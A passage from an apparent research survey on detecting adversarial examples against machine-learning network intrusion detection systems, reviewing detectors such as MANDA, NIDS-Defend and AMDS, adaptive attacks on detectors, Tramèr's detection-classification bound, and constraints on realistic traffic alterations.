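If the four nearest flows are at distances of 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 and 1, the LID estimate is 1.7. If they are mostly farther out, at 0.50, 0.71, 0.87 and 1, it doubles to 3.4. Yuan and colleagues expected adversarial examples to have higher values than clean flows. They set k to 10 and passed any flow that the detector flagged to a second IDS, which labels a flow according to the flows around it. The strongest attack cut the original IDS's accuracy to 17.9%, while the combined system stayed above 70%. The second IDS contributed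 to this improvement, and the LID formula also works on features, so the result doesn't show that the activations were necessary.

### Detectors that use only the features

NIDS-Defend, which Khettaf and Bouzar-Benlabiod introduced in *Defending The Defender* (2022), first tests traffic in groups of ten flows and then examines the suspicious groups flow by flow. The group test compares the ten flows with a sample of benign traffic. It uses a similarity function k, which is close to 1 for two similar flows and close to 0 for very different ones, and computes

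MMD² = mean k(x, x′) + mean k(y, y′) − 2 · mean k(x, y),

where x and x′ come from the new group and y and y′ from the benign sample. The result, the squared maximum mean discrepancy, is large if flows resemble others in their own group more than those in the other group. Random resampling then gives the probability that chance alone would produce such a large difference, and the test flags the group if this probability is below 0.5%.

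The second step is TabNet, a neural network for tabular data. Khettaf and Bouzar-Benlabiod trained it on NSL-KDD to label flows benign, attack or adversarial, with adversarial examples from FGSM, PGD, DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner and JSMA, a method that changes the most influential features. They then added two methods that TabNet had not seen, Boundary and HopSkipJump, which need only the labels that an IDS assigns. Here is how TabNet labelled the altered attacks:

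| Attack | In the training data | Adversarial | Attack | Benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA | Yes | 83.5% | 8.5% | 8.0% |
| DeepFool | Yes | 73.4% | 9.3% | 17.2% |
| Carlini-Wagner | Yes | 52.2% | 20.2% | 27.6% |
| Boundary | No | 73.0% | 15.1% | 12.0% |
| HopSkipJump | No | 81.5% | 12.1% | 6.3% |

TabNet caught the two unseen methods about as well as the known ones. This may be because Boundary and HopSkipJump start with large changes and gradually shrink them, so a short search leaves changes that are easy to detect. Carlini-Wagner was the hardest to detect, as it was for most of Debicha and colleagues' detectors. The paper doesn't report TabNet's false alarm rate, but the model's accuracy over the three labels was only 72%.

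The group test did much worse on mixed traffic than on groups of adversarial samples, where it flagged 100% of the Boundary groups and 96% of the HopSkipJump groups. Khettaf and Bouzar-Benlabiod then mixed altered flows with ordinary attacks and benign traffic, and reported a "false positive rate" of 19.26% and a "true negative rate" of 12.56%. These two rates should add up to 100%, but instead all four outcomes do, so the figures must be shares of all groups. The test therefore flagged 19.26 out of every 31.82 groups without altered flows, a false alarm rate of 61%. A likely cause is that it compares every group with benign traffic, and ordinary attacks also differ from benign traffic.

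Alatawi's AR-NIDS also has three labels, but it replaces the IDS instead of working alongside it. It is an ensemble of decision trees built with LightGBM and trained on ordinary and altered flows. The data come from NF-UQ-NIDS, which combines several older datasets, and include 6.3 million flows and twenty kinds of attack. Alatawi created the altered flows with eight methods, using a separate neural network as the target, and tested whether these flows also fooled other models.

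According to the abstract, the ensemble cut average attack success from 0.41 to 0.03, but the results section gives 0.56 as the starting point. The recall figures support 0.56. On average, the fifteen undefended models caught 87% of ordinary attacks but only 67% of ordinary and altered attacks together, so they missed about 55% of the altered ones. Both starting points exaggerate the benefit, because the average includes some weak models. By the same calculation, an undefended LightGBM model missed only about 25% of altered attacks, so it is fairer to compare 0.25 with 0.03.

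A second model in AR-NIDS identifies which of the eight methods produced an altered flow. It was right 97% of the time, and almost perfect for FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and ZOO. So the features alone contain strong traces of each method, at least when the attacker edits them directly. The ensemble could therefore have learned these traces rather than anything common to adversarial examples. Alatawi trained and tested the ensemble on the same methods, so its performance on a new one is unknown.

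### Detectors that also use the outputs of the IDS

A detector can take the probabilities that the IDS assigns without looking at its hidden layers. Wang, Chen and colleagues did this in *MANDA* (2022), which combines two scores. The first measures whether the IDS disagrees with a flow's neighbours. A separate model estimates the probabilities p of the two labels from the flow's position among the training data, and the IDS supplies its own probabilities q. The score is

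s₁ = ‖p‖ + ‖q‖ − ‖p + q‖.

The score is 0 when the two models agree exactly. If the neighbours give a 90% probability of an attack and the IDS gives 20%, the score is 0.31. An altered attack gets a high score if it still resembles other attacks but the IDS labels it benign.

The second score measures how close the flow is to the boundary where the label changes. MANDA adds small random noise to the flow many times and checks how much the output of the IDS varies:

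s₂ = mean ‖qᵢ‖ − ‖mean qᵢ‖.

In the two-neuron example, the flow that Carlini-Wagner altered lies on the boundary, so about half of the noisy copies would get each label. An attack with a larger safety margin would lower this score, but the first score could still detect it. A logistic regression trained on clean and adversarial examples combines the two scores into one decision.

Wang and colleagues tested MANDA on an IDS with a single hidden layer of 50 neurons. They held categorical features fixed, kept related features consistent and limited how far the others could change. With a limit of 10% of each feature's range, the Carlini-Wagner attack reduced the accuracy of the IDS on NSL-KDD from 91% to 35%. Without these limits, it reduced accuracy to zero. At a false alarm rate of 5%, MANDA caught 98.41% of Carlini-Wagner samples on NSL-KDD and 98.50% on CICIDS2017. These detection rates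 cover only adversarial examples that had fooled the IDS.

At a prevalence of 1%, MANDA's precision would be about 0.17, compared with 0.10 for Pawlicki's random forest. Both experiments used CICIDS2017 and Carlini-Wagner, but their attack settings, IDSs and clean flows differed, so the gap is only weak evidence about the value of reading activations. Wang and colleagues found that MANDA did better than an older detector, Artifact, on the same data and attacks. In its original form, Artifact measures how common an input's activations are in the last hidden layer, so this is a rare direct comparison between a detector that reads activations and one that does not. But the two detectors differ in nearly every other way too, so the result can't isolate the effect of reading activations.

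MANDA did poorly when Meskini, Alcaraz and colleagues re-implemented it in *Analysis of Transferable Adversarial Evasion Attack Detection in IoT and Industrial ADS* (2025). They used records from electric-vehicle charging stations, with 6 features, and sensor readings from a model clean room, with 11. They created adversarial examples on a substitute network and tested several detectors on the same data and attacks:

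| Detector | F1, charging stations | F1, clean room |
|---|---|---|
| CatBoost on raw features | 0.93–0.95 | 0.99 |
| Neural network on raw features | 0.85–0.92 | 0.62–0.66 |
| MANDA | 0.22–0.44 | 0.00–0.57 |
| Isolation forest | 0.33–0.34 | 0.40–0.42 |

CatBoost, like LightGBM, builds many decision trees in sequence. It had adversarial examples in its training data, but so did MANDA's logistic regression. MANDA's low scores may be partly due to failed attacks. An attack at the smallest strength barely changed the protected models' detection rate, so most altered samples kept their correct label. MANDA's first score depends on a disagreement that doesn't exist in such cases. The same limitation applied to the second, hardened IDS in Debicha and colleagues' comparison.

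Although Meskini and colleagues did not use network flows or test a detector that uses activations, an ordinary classifier on raw features performed strongly in their study. A detector that uses activations should have to beat that classifier on the same data.

### Making the IDS itself harder to fool

Adversarial training adds no detector. Engineers generate adversarial examples while they train the IDS and teach it to label them correctly. Mądry and colleagues write the aim as

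min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of J(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where θ stands for the network's weights and E for the average over the training data. The inner part finds the most damaging change within the budget, and the outer part adjusts the weights to withstand it. An altered attack keeps the label "attack", so the network learns to ignore the alteration, whereas AR-NIDS learns to recognise it.

Yuan and colleagues argue that this defence is poorly suited to intrusion detection. Engineers would have to keep retraining the IDS as attacks change, and the shifted boundary between labels could reduce accuracy on clean traffic. Where thousands of flows pass every second, even a small drop would cause hundreds of false alarms.

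The second concern didn't apply to the results in *AMDS* (Olukola and Rahimi, 2026), which compared adversarial training with a detector. The study trained six classifiers of different kinds on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and combined their votes. Adversarial training with PGD raised accuracy on clean traffic from 98.3% to 99.3%, but average accuracy against five attacks that search for damaging changes fell slightly, from 92.5% to 92.0%.

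Their own system, AMDS, combines three warning signs: uncertainty in the vote, disagreement between the classifiers and the distance of the features from typical benign traffic. On the same data and attacks, its overall accuracy was 84.8%, compared with 80.3% for adversarial training. The gain came from two cruder attacks, one that adds random noise and one that shifts every feature by a fixed amount. On the other five attacks, AMDS was one percentage point less accurate than adversarial training. On UNSW-NB15, it was no better than the undefended classifiers.

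AMDS may be much weaker as a detector than these accuracies suggest. Olukola and Rahimi report an AUC of 0.943 for FGSM, but a detection rate of only 2.4% with a threshold meant to give a false alarm rate of 10%. These figures can't all describe the same detector, because a detection rate of 2.4% at a 10% false alarm rate limits the AUC to 0.1 × 0.024 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.902. The discrepancy probably arises because AMDS clears a flow without further checks when the classifiers are confident and agree, so a flow that fools them all never reaches the detector.

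A different way to harden an IDS is to choose a network that is less vulnerable from the start. elShehaby and Matrawy varied the number of hidden layers from one to five, along with the features, the activation function and dropout, a technique that randomly switches off neurons during training. They used a corrected version of CSE-CIC-IDS2018. Attack success rose with depth for FGSM, PGD and BIM alike, while dropout made little difference. They then compared the simplest good network, without any defence, with deeper ones that had received adversarial training. At ε = 0.5, or half a standard deviation per feature, the average attack success was:

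| Network | Features | Adversarial training | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, ReLU | 30 | No | Below 0.3 |
| Four and five hidden layers, ReLU | 123 | Yes | Above 0.5 and 0.6 |
| Four and five hidden layers, ELU or Tanh | 123 | Yes | Close to 1.0 |

ELU and Tanh are smoother alternatives to ReLU. The small network lost almost no performance on clean traffic, with an F1 score of 0.995, and trained in about eight seconds.

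All the networks were tested against the same three attack methods on the same dataset, but the small one had fewer layers, used fewer features and had no adversarial training. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a simple design is better than adversarial training. A small network with adversarial training might have done best.

ReLU's advantage may also be smaller than it appears. elShehaby and Matrawy attribute it to gradient masking. A ReLU neuron with a negative input has a gradient of exactly 0, which gives the attack no direction to follow. But a change that fools the IDS can exist even if the gradient doesn't point to it. An attacker could look for one on a Tanh copy of the IDS and transfer the result, or use a method such as HopSkipJump that needs no gradients. elShehaby and Matrawy tested neither, so 0.3 may understate the success rate of a more flexible attacker.

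In their results, attacks made the shallow networks much less confident but left the deepest ones confident in their wrong labels. The paper defines the loss of confidence by the correct label's probability, but that must fall sharply whenever an attack makes a confident network switch labels, so the measurements probably refer to whichever label the network chose. If so, a detector that looks only for uncertain outputs would work best on the shallow networks, which need it least. For deep networks, the hidden layers might be more informative than the outputs.

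Simple methods on raw features can also be competitive with a more complex IDS. Soltani, Nejadshamsi and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, combined seven classifiers, an autoencoder and adversarial training. On NSL-KDD traffic that included FGSM attacks and attacks from a generative network, their system had an F1 score of 84.6%, against 81.3% for a plain nearest-neighbour rule. On UNSW-NB15 with the same kinds of attack, the system scored 78.6%, below the 82.9% of the nearest-neighbour rule, which had seen no adversarial examples in training.

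### The missing experiment

No published study of intrusion detection appears to have trained the same classifier once on raw features and once on activations, with the same flows and attacks. Pawlicki could have added this comparison with little extra work by also running the random forest and the nearest-neighbour rule on the features of the training flows, which were already available.

A fuller comparison would give each classifier five inputs in turn: the features, the softmax outputs, all the activations, the features and activations together, and the activations of an untrained network of the same shape. The untrained network is a control that mixes the features into 100 new numbers without having learned anything about intrusions. If its activations work as well as those of the trained IDS, the benefit comes from the mixing rather than from how the IDS responds to a flow.

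The researchers would need to tune every version with equal care and rescale the inputs for the neighbour rule. They would then set every version to the same low false alarm rate on benign flows and compare recall on evading samples for each attack method, including some methods left out of training. With about 5,600 evading samples, they could measure a recall of 0.99 to within about 0.3 percentage points if the samples are independent, which is precise enough to detect even a modest advantage.

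The version with both inputs would be the most informative. If it did no better than the version with features alone, an operator could leave out the activations and use a detector that works with any IDS. If it did better, repeating the test with more training data would help explain why. An advantage that disappeared with more data would mean that activations only make learning easier, as the information-theoretic argument implies for a sufficiently flexible classifier.

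## Results on images, sound and text, and attackers who know the detector

The idea of detecting adversarial examples from a network's activations comes from image recognition. Researchers there have also tested it against attackers who know about the detector, which is rarely done in intrusion detection. The best-known methods date from 2017 to 2019 and are now dated, but the detectors of Pawlicki and of Debicha and colleagues closely resemble them.

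### Early detectors for images

In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) attached a small detector network to one layer of a 32-layer image classifier. They trained the classifier on CIFAR-10 photographs, froze its weights and made an adversarial copy of every training image. They then trained the detector to tell the copies from the originals using that layer's output.

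Half of the test images were adversarial, so random guessing would be 50% accurate. The detector was more than 80% accurate on every attack that pushed the classifier's accuracy below 30%, and more than 90% accurate on those that pushed it below 10%. A middle layer worked best for FGSM and BIM, and a later one for DeepFool. This fits Wójcik and colleagues' finding that DeepFool images look normal for several layers.

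Detectors trained on small changes also caught larger changes made by the same attack, but detectors trained on larger changes were worse at catching small ones. How well a detector worked on other attacks depended on the dataset. With CIFAR-10, detectors trained on DeepFool did poorly on other attacks, but with ten classes from ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, they scored 81–91% on every attack. Debicha and colleagues later found a similar difference between NSL-KDD and CICIDS2017 for detectors trained on Carlini-Wagner.

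A detector can score poorly because its training missed a usable signal in the activations. On ImageNet, a detector trained on a weak variant of BIM did no better than guessing, but one trained on a stronger variant scored 78% on the weak variant. Something similar may explain why one detector in Debicha and colleagues' parallel IDS did no better than chance.

*Non-Intrusive Detection of Adversarial Deep Learning Attacks via Observer Networks* (2020) extended the approach by giving every hidden layer its own detector and combining the detectors' outputs. Average accuracy over four attacks was 92.74% on one dataset and 90.53% on another.

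The ERCIM News article describes a method by Carrara and colleagues that stores the activations of ordinary training images along with their usual labels. If the network labels a new image "dog" but the closest stored activations mostly belong to cats, the label is suspicious. The method needs no adversarial examples for training, unlike Pawlicki's nearest-neighbour rule, which looks for neighbours that are themselves adversarial. MANDA's first score applies much the same idea as Carrara's method to the features of a flow.

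### A statistical model of normal activations

Miller, Wang and Kesidis (2017), in *When Not to Classify*, also trained their detector without adversarial examples. For each class c, they ran the training images of that class through the network, recorded a layer's outputs z and fitted a probability density f(z|c), which is high for activations common in that class. They expected an altered image to be unusual for the class the network assigns and suspiciously typical of its true class.

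Let a be the assigned class and s the other class whose density is highest for this image. The densities give one estimate of how likely each of the two is:

P(a) = f(z|a) / ( f(z|a) + f(z|s) ), and P(s) = 1 − P(a).

The network's own probabilities, rescaled to add up to 1 over the same two classes, give a second estimate, Q. The detector measures their disagreement with the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

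D = P(a) · ln( P(a)/Q(a) ) + P(s) · ln( P(s)/Q(s) ),

and flags the image if D is above a threshold. An IDS with two labels makes this simple, because there is only one other class. Suppose the IDS gives an altered flood an 80% probability of being benign, but its activations are nine times as common among attacks as among benign flows. Then P is 0.1 for benign and 0.9 for attack, and D is 1.15. If the two estimates agreed, D would be 0.

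A model of a whole layer can miss an attack that disturbs only a few neurons, so the best version of the method models every pair of neurons separately (79,800 pairs for a layer of 400). It computes a combined score for each layer and uses the highest. On CIFAR-10, each of the three modelled layers produced the highest score in at least 23% of detections, so using only one layer would probably have weakened the detector.

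Against Carlini-Wagner samples on CIFAR-10, this version had a recall of 81% at a false alarm rate of 12%. If 1% of the inputs were adversarial, only about 6% of its alarms would be correct. The false alarm rate rose to 19% on unattacked images that the network misclassified. In an IDS, some false alarms of this kind could be useful because they would be on ordinary attacks that the IDS had missed.

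Miller and colleagues also tried a detector that ignores activations and just counts the separate white regions in an image. JSMA changes a few pixels drastically, which leaves isolated white specks on images of handwritten digits. The count gave an AUC of 0.97, compared with 0.94 for a model of the activations of whole layers and 0.99 for the version that modelled pairs of neurons.

### Dense layers in image, text and speech networks

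*DLA* (Sperl, Kao and colleagues, 2019) uses only the outputs of a network's dense, or fully connected, layers, the kind that make up Pawlicki's IDS. A second network, the alarm model, takes these outputs and labels the input benign or adversarial. *A³* later adapted this method to ordinary intrusions. Sperl and colleagues trained a separate alarm model for each attack method and recommend using only adversarial examples that fool the network.

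On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, F1 scores for known attacks ranged from 0.975 to 0.993. On CIFAR-10 they ranged from 0.727 to 0.855. The paper also tests each alarm model on attacks it was not trained on and reports accuracy A and F1. If half the images are adversarial, these two figures determine recall r and the false alarm rate f:

r = F1 · (1 − A) / (1 − F1)
f = r + 1 − 2A.

Here are the results for one of the two CIFAR-10 networks. They agree with the rates that the paper reports directly for known attacks:

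| Trained on | Recall, FGSM | Recall, PGD | Recall, DeepFool | Recall, Carlini-Wagner | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 87% | 87% | 86% | 36% | 19% |
| PGD | 85% | 85% | 85% | 34% | 17% |
| DeepFool | 86% | 87% | 87% | 30% | 16% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 64% | 59% | 56% | 72% | 24% |
| All attack methods | 98% | 98% | 98% | 92% | 57% |

Detectors trained on FGSM, PGD or DeepFool detected the other two attacks almost perfectly. On CIFAR-10, detectors trained on methods other than Carlini-Wagner flagged Carlini-Wagner images only about twice as often as ordinary ones. They did better on MNIST, detecting 45–75% of Carlini-Wagner images with false alarm rates of 1–2%. Sperl and colleagues conclude that the method will most likely detect future, unknown attacks. The CIFAR-10 results don't support that conclusion for attacks that make very small changes, and Debicha and colleagues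 found the same weakness in intrusion detection.

The model trained on all attack methods flagged more than half of the unaltered images, though Sperl and colleagues describe it as superior because of its high F1 scores. The combined data seem to have contained about five adversarial images for every unaltered one, which would tend to make a detector raise too many alarms. The model's F1 score on such data was 0.932, and flagging every image would have scored about 0.909.

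The experiments on text and speech were smaller. For text, Sperl and colleagues replaced words in film reviews with similar ones until a network misjudged whether the review was positive. The alarm model detected these altered reviews with an F1 score of 0.960. For speech, they altered recordings that a network transcribes, and the alarm model's F1 score was 0.820. A detector that flags everything scores 0.667 on a balanced set, so the speech result is only moderately good. Each experiment used a single attack method, so neither shows how well the alarm model detects unseen attacks.

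Sperl and colleagues added random noise of the same size as the adversarial changes to ordinary images. F1 scores fell by at most about 10%, so the alarm models were not simply flagging noise. The researchers also trained an alarm model to detect images that the network misclassifies without an attack, and it failed. This suggests that the alarm models respond to something more specific than misclassification.

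### Activations as a graph

*NeuroTrace* (Ben Hmida, Khan and colleagues, 2026) represents an input's activations as a graph. Each node stands for a neuron, or a group of neurons in an image network, and stores a summary of its activation. An edge connects two nodes if one feeds into the other, and stores the learned weight between them. The graph leaves out nodes with activations below a threshold. In the two-neuron IDS, for example, a flow with activations (0, 0.80) would produce a graph without the first neuron.

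A graph neural network then classifies the graph. In each of three rounds, every node combines its own values with an average of its neighbours' values. The network then averages over all nodes and outputs the probability that the input is adversarial. Ben Hmida and colleagues argue that attacks disturb how signals pass between layers, and that detectors that examine each layer separately can miss this. However, the weights are the same for every input, so the graph contains no more information than a full list of activations and can only make the relevant patterns easier to learn.

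On CIFAR-10, detectors tested on the attack they were trained on had accuracies of 96.75% to 99%. At a false alarm rate of 1%, their recall was 89% to 99%. These results are strong, but each test had only 200 unaltered images, so a 1% rate means two false alarms.

For the transfer test, Ben Hmida and colleagues trained a detector on three white-box attacks and tested it on three black-box ones, then did the reverse. Accuracy was at least 96.67% in every case. The published percentages are consistent with test sets of 30 altered and 30 unaltered images. Even with no misses among 30 altered images, the true miss rate could be as high as about 10%.

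The attacks could also change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, about ten times the limit of 8/255 used in many CIFAR-10 studies. Changes of that size are generally easier to detect. The tests didn't include Carlini-Wagner or DeepFool.

The malware tests are closer to intrusion detection, because the two target networks are fully connected and take lists of features as input. The detectors separated altered from unaltered inputs perfectly, but Ben Hmida and colleagues tested each detector only on the attack it was trained on. They measured about 4 seconds per input to build a graph for one malware network and 25 seconds for the other, but elsewhere in the paper they estimate 5 to 10 milliseconds for the slower one. Even the lower estimate could be a problem for an IDS that handles hundreds of flows per second. They recommend the method mainly for offline analysis and acknowledge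 that they did not test it against an adaptive attacker.

### The defeat of ten detectors

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten detectors from seven papers and defeated all of them. They considered an attacker who is unaware of the detector, one who knows everything about it, and one who knows how it works but has no access to the trained model. Even against the unaware attacker, six of the ten did much worse than their makers had believed, because the Carlini-Wagner attack was stronger than those in the original tests.

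Three of the detectors used hidden layers. One was the detector of Metzen and colleagues. Another, by Li and Li, compressed the outputs of successive layers and passed them to a chain of SVMs. The third was Artifact, by Feinman and colleagues, which scores how common an image's activations are and which Wang and colleagues later compared with MANDA. The table shows how the three fared:

| Detector | Attacker unaware of it | Attacker who knows it |
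|---|---|---|
| Metzen and colleagues | 81% recall at a 28% false alarm rate on CIFAR-10 | Defeated, with changes 34% larger on average |
| Li and Li | 56% recall at a 40% false alarm rate on CIFAR-10, first SVM only | Already ineffective |
| Feinman and colleagues | Effective on MNIST, ineffective on CIFAR-10 | Defeated on MNIST, with changes 86% larger on average |

Metzen and colleagues' detector had caught 99% of the adversarial examples from FGSM and JSMA, so the choice of attack alone determined whether it was excellent or poor. On CIFAR-10, Feinman and colleagues' detector scored 80% of adversarial images as more normal than the originals, so no threshold could have made it useful.

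Even when a defence forced attackers to make larger changes, the altered CIFAR-10 photographs still looked the same as the originals. On MNIST, the changes needed against Feinman and colleagues' detector were just becoming visible. For network traffic, which people don't judge by eye, the question is whether the larger changes would stop an attack from working.

Detectors that used raw pixels also failed, so the study gives no reason to prefer raw inputs to activations. Carlini and Wagner think raw pixels are too simple a basis for detection in images. This may not apply to traffic features, which engineers have already chosen because they are informative.

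Carlini and Wagner's results are also relevant to two detectors for network traffic. NIDS-Defend tests groups of flows with the maximum mean discrepancy, and they found that this test could not distinguish 100 images altered by the Carlini-Wagner attack from ordinary ones. MANDA's second score resembles the most resilient defence in their study, which randomly switched off neurons and measured how much the output varied. Attackers had to make changes about five times larger to evade that defence on CIFAR-10, but they still succeeded 98% of the time.

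Keeping the trained detector secret provided little protection. Carlini and Wagner trained two detectors of the kind Metzen and colleagues designed, each on a separate half of a dataset. Of the adversarial examples made to evade one detector, 84% also evaded the other, and larger changes to the inputs raised this to 98%. An outsider would find it harder to get suitable training data if the detector were trained on a company's private traffic, but not if it were trained on a public dataset such as CICIDS2017.

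### Detectors tested by their own makers

Metzen and colleagues attacked a classifier and their own detector together, and the detector's accuracy fell close to 50%. They then trained a new detector against attackers who kept adapting to it, and its accuracy stayed above 70%. But the attacker could change each colour value by at most 1 on a scale of 0 to 255, so the test gives little evidence about larger changes.

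Miller and colleagues found that an attacker who knew their detector could fool both models in at most about 25% of attempts, at a false alarm rate of 14%. Ordinary Carlini-Wagner samples escaped detection 19% of the time at a false alarm rate of 12%, so complete knowledge of the detector seemed to help very little. But the attacker's search used no gradients and adjusted one pixel at a time, so a more effective search might well have succeeded more often.

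In the tests by Sperl and colleagues, the adaptive attacker succeeded 99% of the time on MNIST and 84.1% of the time on CIFAR-10. But the detector forced the attacker to make larger changes to the images. The average change rose by 62% on MNIST and from 0.14 to 5.06, a factor of 36, on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner had already measured an increase of 86% on MNIST for Feinman and colleagues' detector, although Sperl and colleagues present their 62% as a clear improvement on related defences, for which they give a figure of 10%.

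The large increase on CIFAR-10 may be partly due to a short search. The attack ran for up to 3,000 iterations in each of 20 rounds on MNIST, but only 100 in each of 5 rounds on CIFAR-10. A longer search usually finds smaller changes that succeed, so 5.06 could be well above what an attacker needs.

*MeetSafe* (2025), a newer detector that uses selected hidden-layer outputs of image networks, has a reported accuracy of 96% against classic attacks and 74% against adaptive ones. On a balanced test set, 74% accuracy means that recall exceeds the false alarm rate by 48 percentage points, so if the false alarm rate were 10%, the detector would catch 58% of adversarial samples. It still provides some protection against the adaptive attacks tested, but far less than the 96% suggests.

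### Why a very robust detector would be surprising

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that anyone with a detector that is robust to changes of size ε can build a classifier that is robust to changes of size ε/2, although the classifier may be far too slow to use. Detection is therefore closer in difficulty to correct classification than it seems, even though a detector only has to detect that something is wrong.

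The IDS and detector are robust on a flow if they label the original correctly without flagging it, and either flag or correctly label every altered version within distance ε. If the detector doesn't flag a flow, the new classifier outputs the IDS's label. Otherwise, it searches all points within ε/2 of the flow for one that the detector doesn't flag, and outputs the IDS's label for that point.

The malicious flow (0.35, 0.30) shows why this works. Suppose the two models are robust for this flow when each feature changes by at most 0.05. An attacker changes each feature by 0.025, to (0.325, 0.325), and the detector flags the result. The classifier then searches for an unflagged point within 0.025 of the altered flow. At least one exists, because the original flow is in that region and the detector doesn't flag it. Any point the search finds is at most 0.025 from the altered flow, which is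 0.025 from the original, so it is within 0.05 of the original. Every unflagged point in that range has the correct label, "attack".

The same principle applies to error-correcting codes: a code that can detect two errors in a message can correct one.

The search makes the classifier slow, but building it takes no additional training data. Tramèr argues that a lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does, so even a very slow classifier would be a breakthrough if it were far more robust than the best existing ones. This argument is a judgement based on current evidence and is not part of the proof.

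The result can be used to check published detectors. Tramèr subtracts a detector's miss rate, its false alarm rate and the classifier's ordinary error rate from 1. This gives the lowest robust accuracy that the published figures imply, assuming the tested attacks are the worst possible. Tramèr then compares this accuracy with the robust accuracy of the best known classifier at half the distance. For 12 of 14 detectors, the implied accuracy was higher than that of any known classifier.

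One of the 12, a detector by Miller and colleagues, has an implied accuracy of at least 75% for changes up to 2.9, while the best classifier reached only 30% at 1.45. Another detector did well in an adaptive test on MNIST that allowed changes larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker allowed changes that large could reduce any detector to guessing, so the test's attack must have been too weak.

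Results for defences with a mathematical guarantee closely match the theory. On CIFAR-10, one such detector had a guaranteed accuracy of 37% for changes up to 8/255, and the best comparable classifier had 39% for changes up to 4/255. With both distances doubled, the detector had 32% and the classifier had 33%.

The same calculation applies to NeuroTrace. Its image classifier had an error rate of about 5%. On APGD, a stronger variant of PGD, the detector missed 1% of altered images and raised false alarms on 4% of the others. These three rates imply a classifier that is right at least 90% of the time for changes up to 0.15. The best classifier in Tramèr's comparison was right 44% of the time for changes up to about 0.05. Ben Hmida and colleagues don't claim such robustness, so their figures are best read as results for particular attacks.

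This check is harder to apply to intrusion detection, because Pawlicki's thesis doesn't give ε and there appears to be no established record of robust classifiers on NSL-KDD or CICIDS2017 to compare with. The proof also assumes that distance is the same in both directions. That isn't true for an attacker who can add packets to a connection but can't remove any, so the factor of two may not hold for such attacks.

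### Forests and nearest neighbours without gradients

Pawlicki's two best detectors, the random forest and the nearest-neighbour rule, have no useful gradient. A small change in an activation usually leaves every tree's vote the same, and a vote changes abruptly when an activation crosses a threshold. The nearest-neighbour vote behaves similarly. An attacker who relies on gradients can still compute them for the IDS but has no useful gradient for evading the detector.

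This may help. Miller and colleagues describe an earlier detector that rounded activations before passing them to an SVM. Its makers argued that it would resist even fully informed attackers because its gradients were hard to compute or zero almost everywhere. But a missing gradient only makes the inputs that fool a model harder to find and doesn't remove them, as may have happened with elShehaby and Matrawy's ReLU networks.

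The closest evidence on nearest neighbours comes from Feinman and colleagues' detector, which Carlini and Wagner consider essentially a nearest-neighbour classifier that uses a network's activations. They defeated it on MNIST while knowing less than 5% of the training examples. But its density score has a gradient, unlike a plain majority vote, so this result doesn't show how well such a vote would resist attack.

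Attackers can also use methods that need no gradients from the detector, such as HopSkipJump or transfer from a substitute model. Tramèr's proof doesn't depend on gradients, so it applies to forests and nearest-neighbour rules as well as neural networks. The randomness in a forest is unlikely to add much protection because it is fixed once training ends, whereas the defence that held up best in Carlini and Wagner's study made new random choices for every input.

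A forest might still be harder to fool in practice. Attacks that use only labels usually need many queries, and an outsider may not be able to see whether the detector raised an alarm. Repeated failures could also alert the operator. But these advantages come mostly from hiding the detector's decisions, which an operator could do with any detector. No published experiment appears to have measured how well a forest or nearest-neighbour rule on an IDS's activations resists an adaptive attacker, so it would be unwise to count the missing gradient as a defence.

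### Adaptive attackers in intrusion detection

No published study of an activation-based detector for adversarial network traffic appears to include an adaptive attacker. In the experiments by Pawlicki and by Debicha and colleagues, the attacks targeted only the IDS, so their recall figures correspond to the easiest of Carlini and Wagner's three cases for a defender.

elShehaby and Matrawy came closer to an adaptive test, though with a different kind of defence. Their networks have no separate detector, so an attacker with white-box access to the network knows the whole defence. Even so, they used only FGSM, BIM and PGD, all of which depend on gradients that their preferred ReLU networks may hide.

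## Tests with traffic that must still work on a network

An intruder sends packets, and software on the defender's side calculates the features from them. Most experiments with adversarial traffic skip the packets and edit the features directly. Such a feature-space attack can produce feature values that no traffic could have, or values that describe traffic that no longer does any harm. A detector's recall on these examples may differ a lot from its recall on attacks that work on a real network.

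### From altered features back to packets

An outside attacker normally has no access to the features after extraction, as elShehaby and Matrawy (2023) point out in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*. The attacker can only change packets (a problem-space attack) and has to find packets that produce the desired features. Pierazzi and colleagues call this the inverse feature-mapping problem.

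Changing traffic to evade detection while keeping it valid is hard because features depend on each other. Take a flow of 10 packets in 2 seconds, or 5 packets per second. Suppose that, according to the gradient, lowering both the duration and the packet rate would lower the alarm score. A feature-space attack lowers each by 10%, to 1.8 seconds and 4.5 packets per second. But 10 packets in 1.8 seconds are 5.6 packets per second, so no 10-packet flow can have both values. To lower the rate to 4.5 with the same 10 packets, the attacker has to spread them over 2.2 seconds. This increases the duration, which may push the alarm score back up. Pierazzi and colleagues call a feature that changes in this way a side-effect feature.

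An attacker can't change some features. A flag that is already 1 can't go any higher, and the number and size of the packets that come back depend on the target. Changing the packets can also make the attack fail. The destination discards a packet whose header gives the wrong length, and an altered payload may no longer contain a working SQL injection. According to elShehaby and Matrawy, even the published problem-space attacks haven't been tested to see whether the altered traffic remains harmful.

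### Valid and coherent changes

*Realistic Adversarial Machine Learning to improve Network Intrusion Detection* (Vitorino, 2023) distinguishes two requirements for changes to a flow. A change is valid if the altered flow could exist on a network, and coherent if the flow still does what its type of attack is supposed to do.

Vitorino's example is Slowloris, an attack that ties up a web server by holding many connections open for as long as possible. The original flow sends a packet every 20 to 30 seconds, and the server closes any connection that is silent for more than 30 seconds. Here are three ways to alter the gaps between packets:

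| Shortest gap | Longest gap | Valid | Coherent | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 s | 28 s | Yes | Yes | The attack still works |
| 18 s | 32 s | Yes | No | The server closes the connection |
| 26 s | 24 s | No | No | No such flow can exist |

An IDS might label all three samples "benign", and an experiment in feature space would count them all as evasions. But only the flow with gaps of 22 to 28 seconds would help an intruder.

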